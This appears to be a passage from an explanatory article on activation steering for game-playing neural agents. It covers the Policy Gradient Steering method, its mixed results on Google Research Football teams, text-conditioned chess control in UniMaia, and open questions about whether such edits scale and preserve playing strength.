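Subtracting averages can fail when a network has no memory. Suppose the unit in the strip game attacks in one game and retreats in another, from the same position. The network received the same input both times, so its activations were (3, 1) in each game and the difference is (0, 0). The activations differ only after the decision. The maze study avoided this problem by comparing different inputs, and the Sokoban network keeps its plan in memory.

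*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) demonstrated the failure of three existing steering methods in a small grid with two routes to a goal. An unedited agent took the upper route 43% of the time, and agents steered with these methods took it between 41% and 49% of the time.

Their own method uses a temporary reward for the desired behaviour. It calculates how the activations would have to change to make each recorded action more likely, and weights that change by how well the action turned out:

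v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

G is the reward that followed, b is a typical reward, and the last term is the direction to change h. In the strip game, that direction is (−0.73, 1.46) for retreating and (0.27, −0.54) for attacking. If retreating earns 1, attacking earns −1 and b is 0, the average over one example of each is v = (−0.5, 1). Adding this to (3, 1) gives scores of 0.5 and 2, so the unit retreats 82% of the time. In the grid, the method raised the upper route's share to 82% and barely lengthened the agent's paths.

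Poupart and colleagues then tried it on already trained teams in Google Research Football. One team, which plays by pressing its opponents, completed an average of 6 passes per match without the steering vector and 29.8 with it. The team attempted five times as many passes, and the share that succeeded stayed at about 47%. With a random vector of the same size, it completed 5.6 passes. With the steering vector, average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but the results varied too much between matches to show whether the team had become weaker.

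The method was less reliable when the researchers applied it to all four teams, using vectors computed from each team's own matches:

| Team | Completed passes, unedited | Completed passes, steered towards passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive passing | 116 | 134 |
| Flank passing | 70 | 28 |
| Group pressure | 6 | 12 |
| Offensive passing | 49 | 64 |

The second team made far fewer passes after an edit meant to produce more. Vectors for winning back the ball had little effect on any team. Anyone using this method would therefore have to test each vector in matches before relying on it.

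### From a sentence to an edit

In all these experiments, a researcher chose a square, a direction, a chess preference or a reward. If a player instead types "go easy on her", another program has to turn the sentence into numbers.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, built such a program for chess. They kept a Leela network's weights fixed and added a second network that reads a sentence and changes the activations after each layer. At first these changes are zero, so the combined system plays exactly as Leela's network does, much as surgery left OpenAI Five's play unchanged. They then trained the added parts on human games from Lichess, along with sentences describing the players' ratings, the time limits and the openings. The finished system can play a requested opening or imitate a requested strength.

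UniMaia shows that a sentence can control a finished network through its activations. But it needed extensive training with requests, which supports the view that an agent must practise with a control signal. The training sentences came from game records, which contain ratings and openings but not a player's wish to go easy on a beginner. Siu and Istead measured success mainly by how well the system predicted human moves, so their results do not establish how much of Leela's strength remains.

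A dictionary of labelled features might need less training. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes a method for Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves. A separate network breaks Maia-2's activations into many features, and the researchers strengthen those that best distinguish positions with a given chess concept from positions without it. A program could then look up the concept named in a request. However, a feature that recognises a concept may not steer the network. In tests on language models, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents could identify features that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the model reliably.

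### Whether the method will scale

Language models offer some evidence that activation editing could work in larger agents. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn a written request into a steering vector. After training on thousands of requests, the network outperformed other activation-steering methods, even on requests it had never seen, and did about as well as putting the request in the prompt. A similar network for a game agent would need thousands of requests paired with examples of the right behaviour. The task would also be harder, because a language model already represents much of what people ask for, while a self-play agent may have no activations that correspond to "beginner" or "fun".

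Another reply is that edits improve as researchers learn more about a network. In Sokoban, the success rate of edits to the agent's own direction rose from 21% to 53% once researchers had found the right channels. They also used what they had learned to get an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, by strengthening the weights that lengthen a planned path. But this understanding took several studies of one small network, and a developer would have to repeat much of the work for a different agent.

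Poupart and colleagues' method doesn't require such understanding, and its edits can be combined. They computed a separate vector for each of three chess tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic, and added all three to a network that imitates club players. On average, this roughly doubled the probability of the correct move in new puzzles. For each type of puzzle, the three vectors together raised that probability more than the matching vector alone. The researchers caution that puzzle results measure a preference for certain tactics rather than playing strength.

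The largest gap in the case for scaling is whether an edited agent would still play well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls steering "a fragile tool" because its effects depend heavily on the layer, the size of the edit and the network, and because improving one behaviour can damage another. Work on robots suggests a partial remedy. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a large fixed edit kept a robot moving fast even in cluttered scenes, where speed made it fail more often. A controller that reduced the edit when speed became harmful gave a better balance between speed and success. A game agent could similarly use its value function to weaken an edit when its winning chances fell too far, but it would then stop following the order in the positions where doing so most reduced its chances of winning.

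The strongest chess programs pose a further difficulty because they rely on search. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess network that follows written requests about style, notes that programs with deep search remain far stronger than any network without it. If a person edited Leela's network to favour sacrifices and then turned search back on, the search would examine the moves that follow each proposed sacrifice and could reject those sacrifices that lose. This would keep the program strong, but a person who wanted the sacrifice anyway would have to change the search as well.
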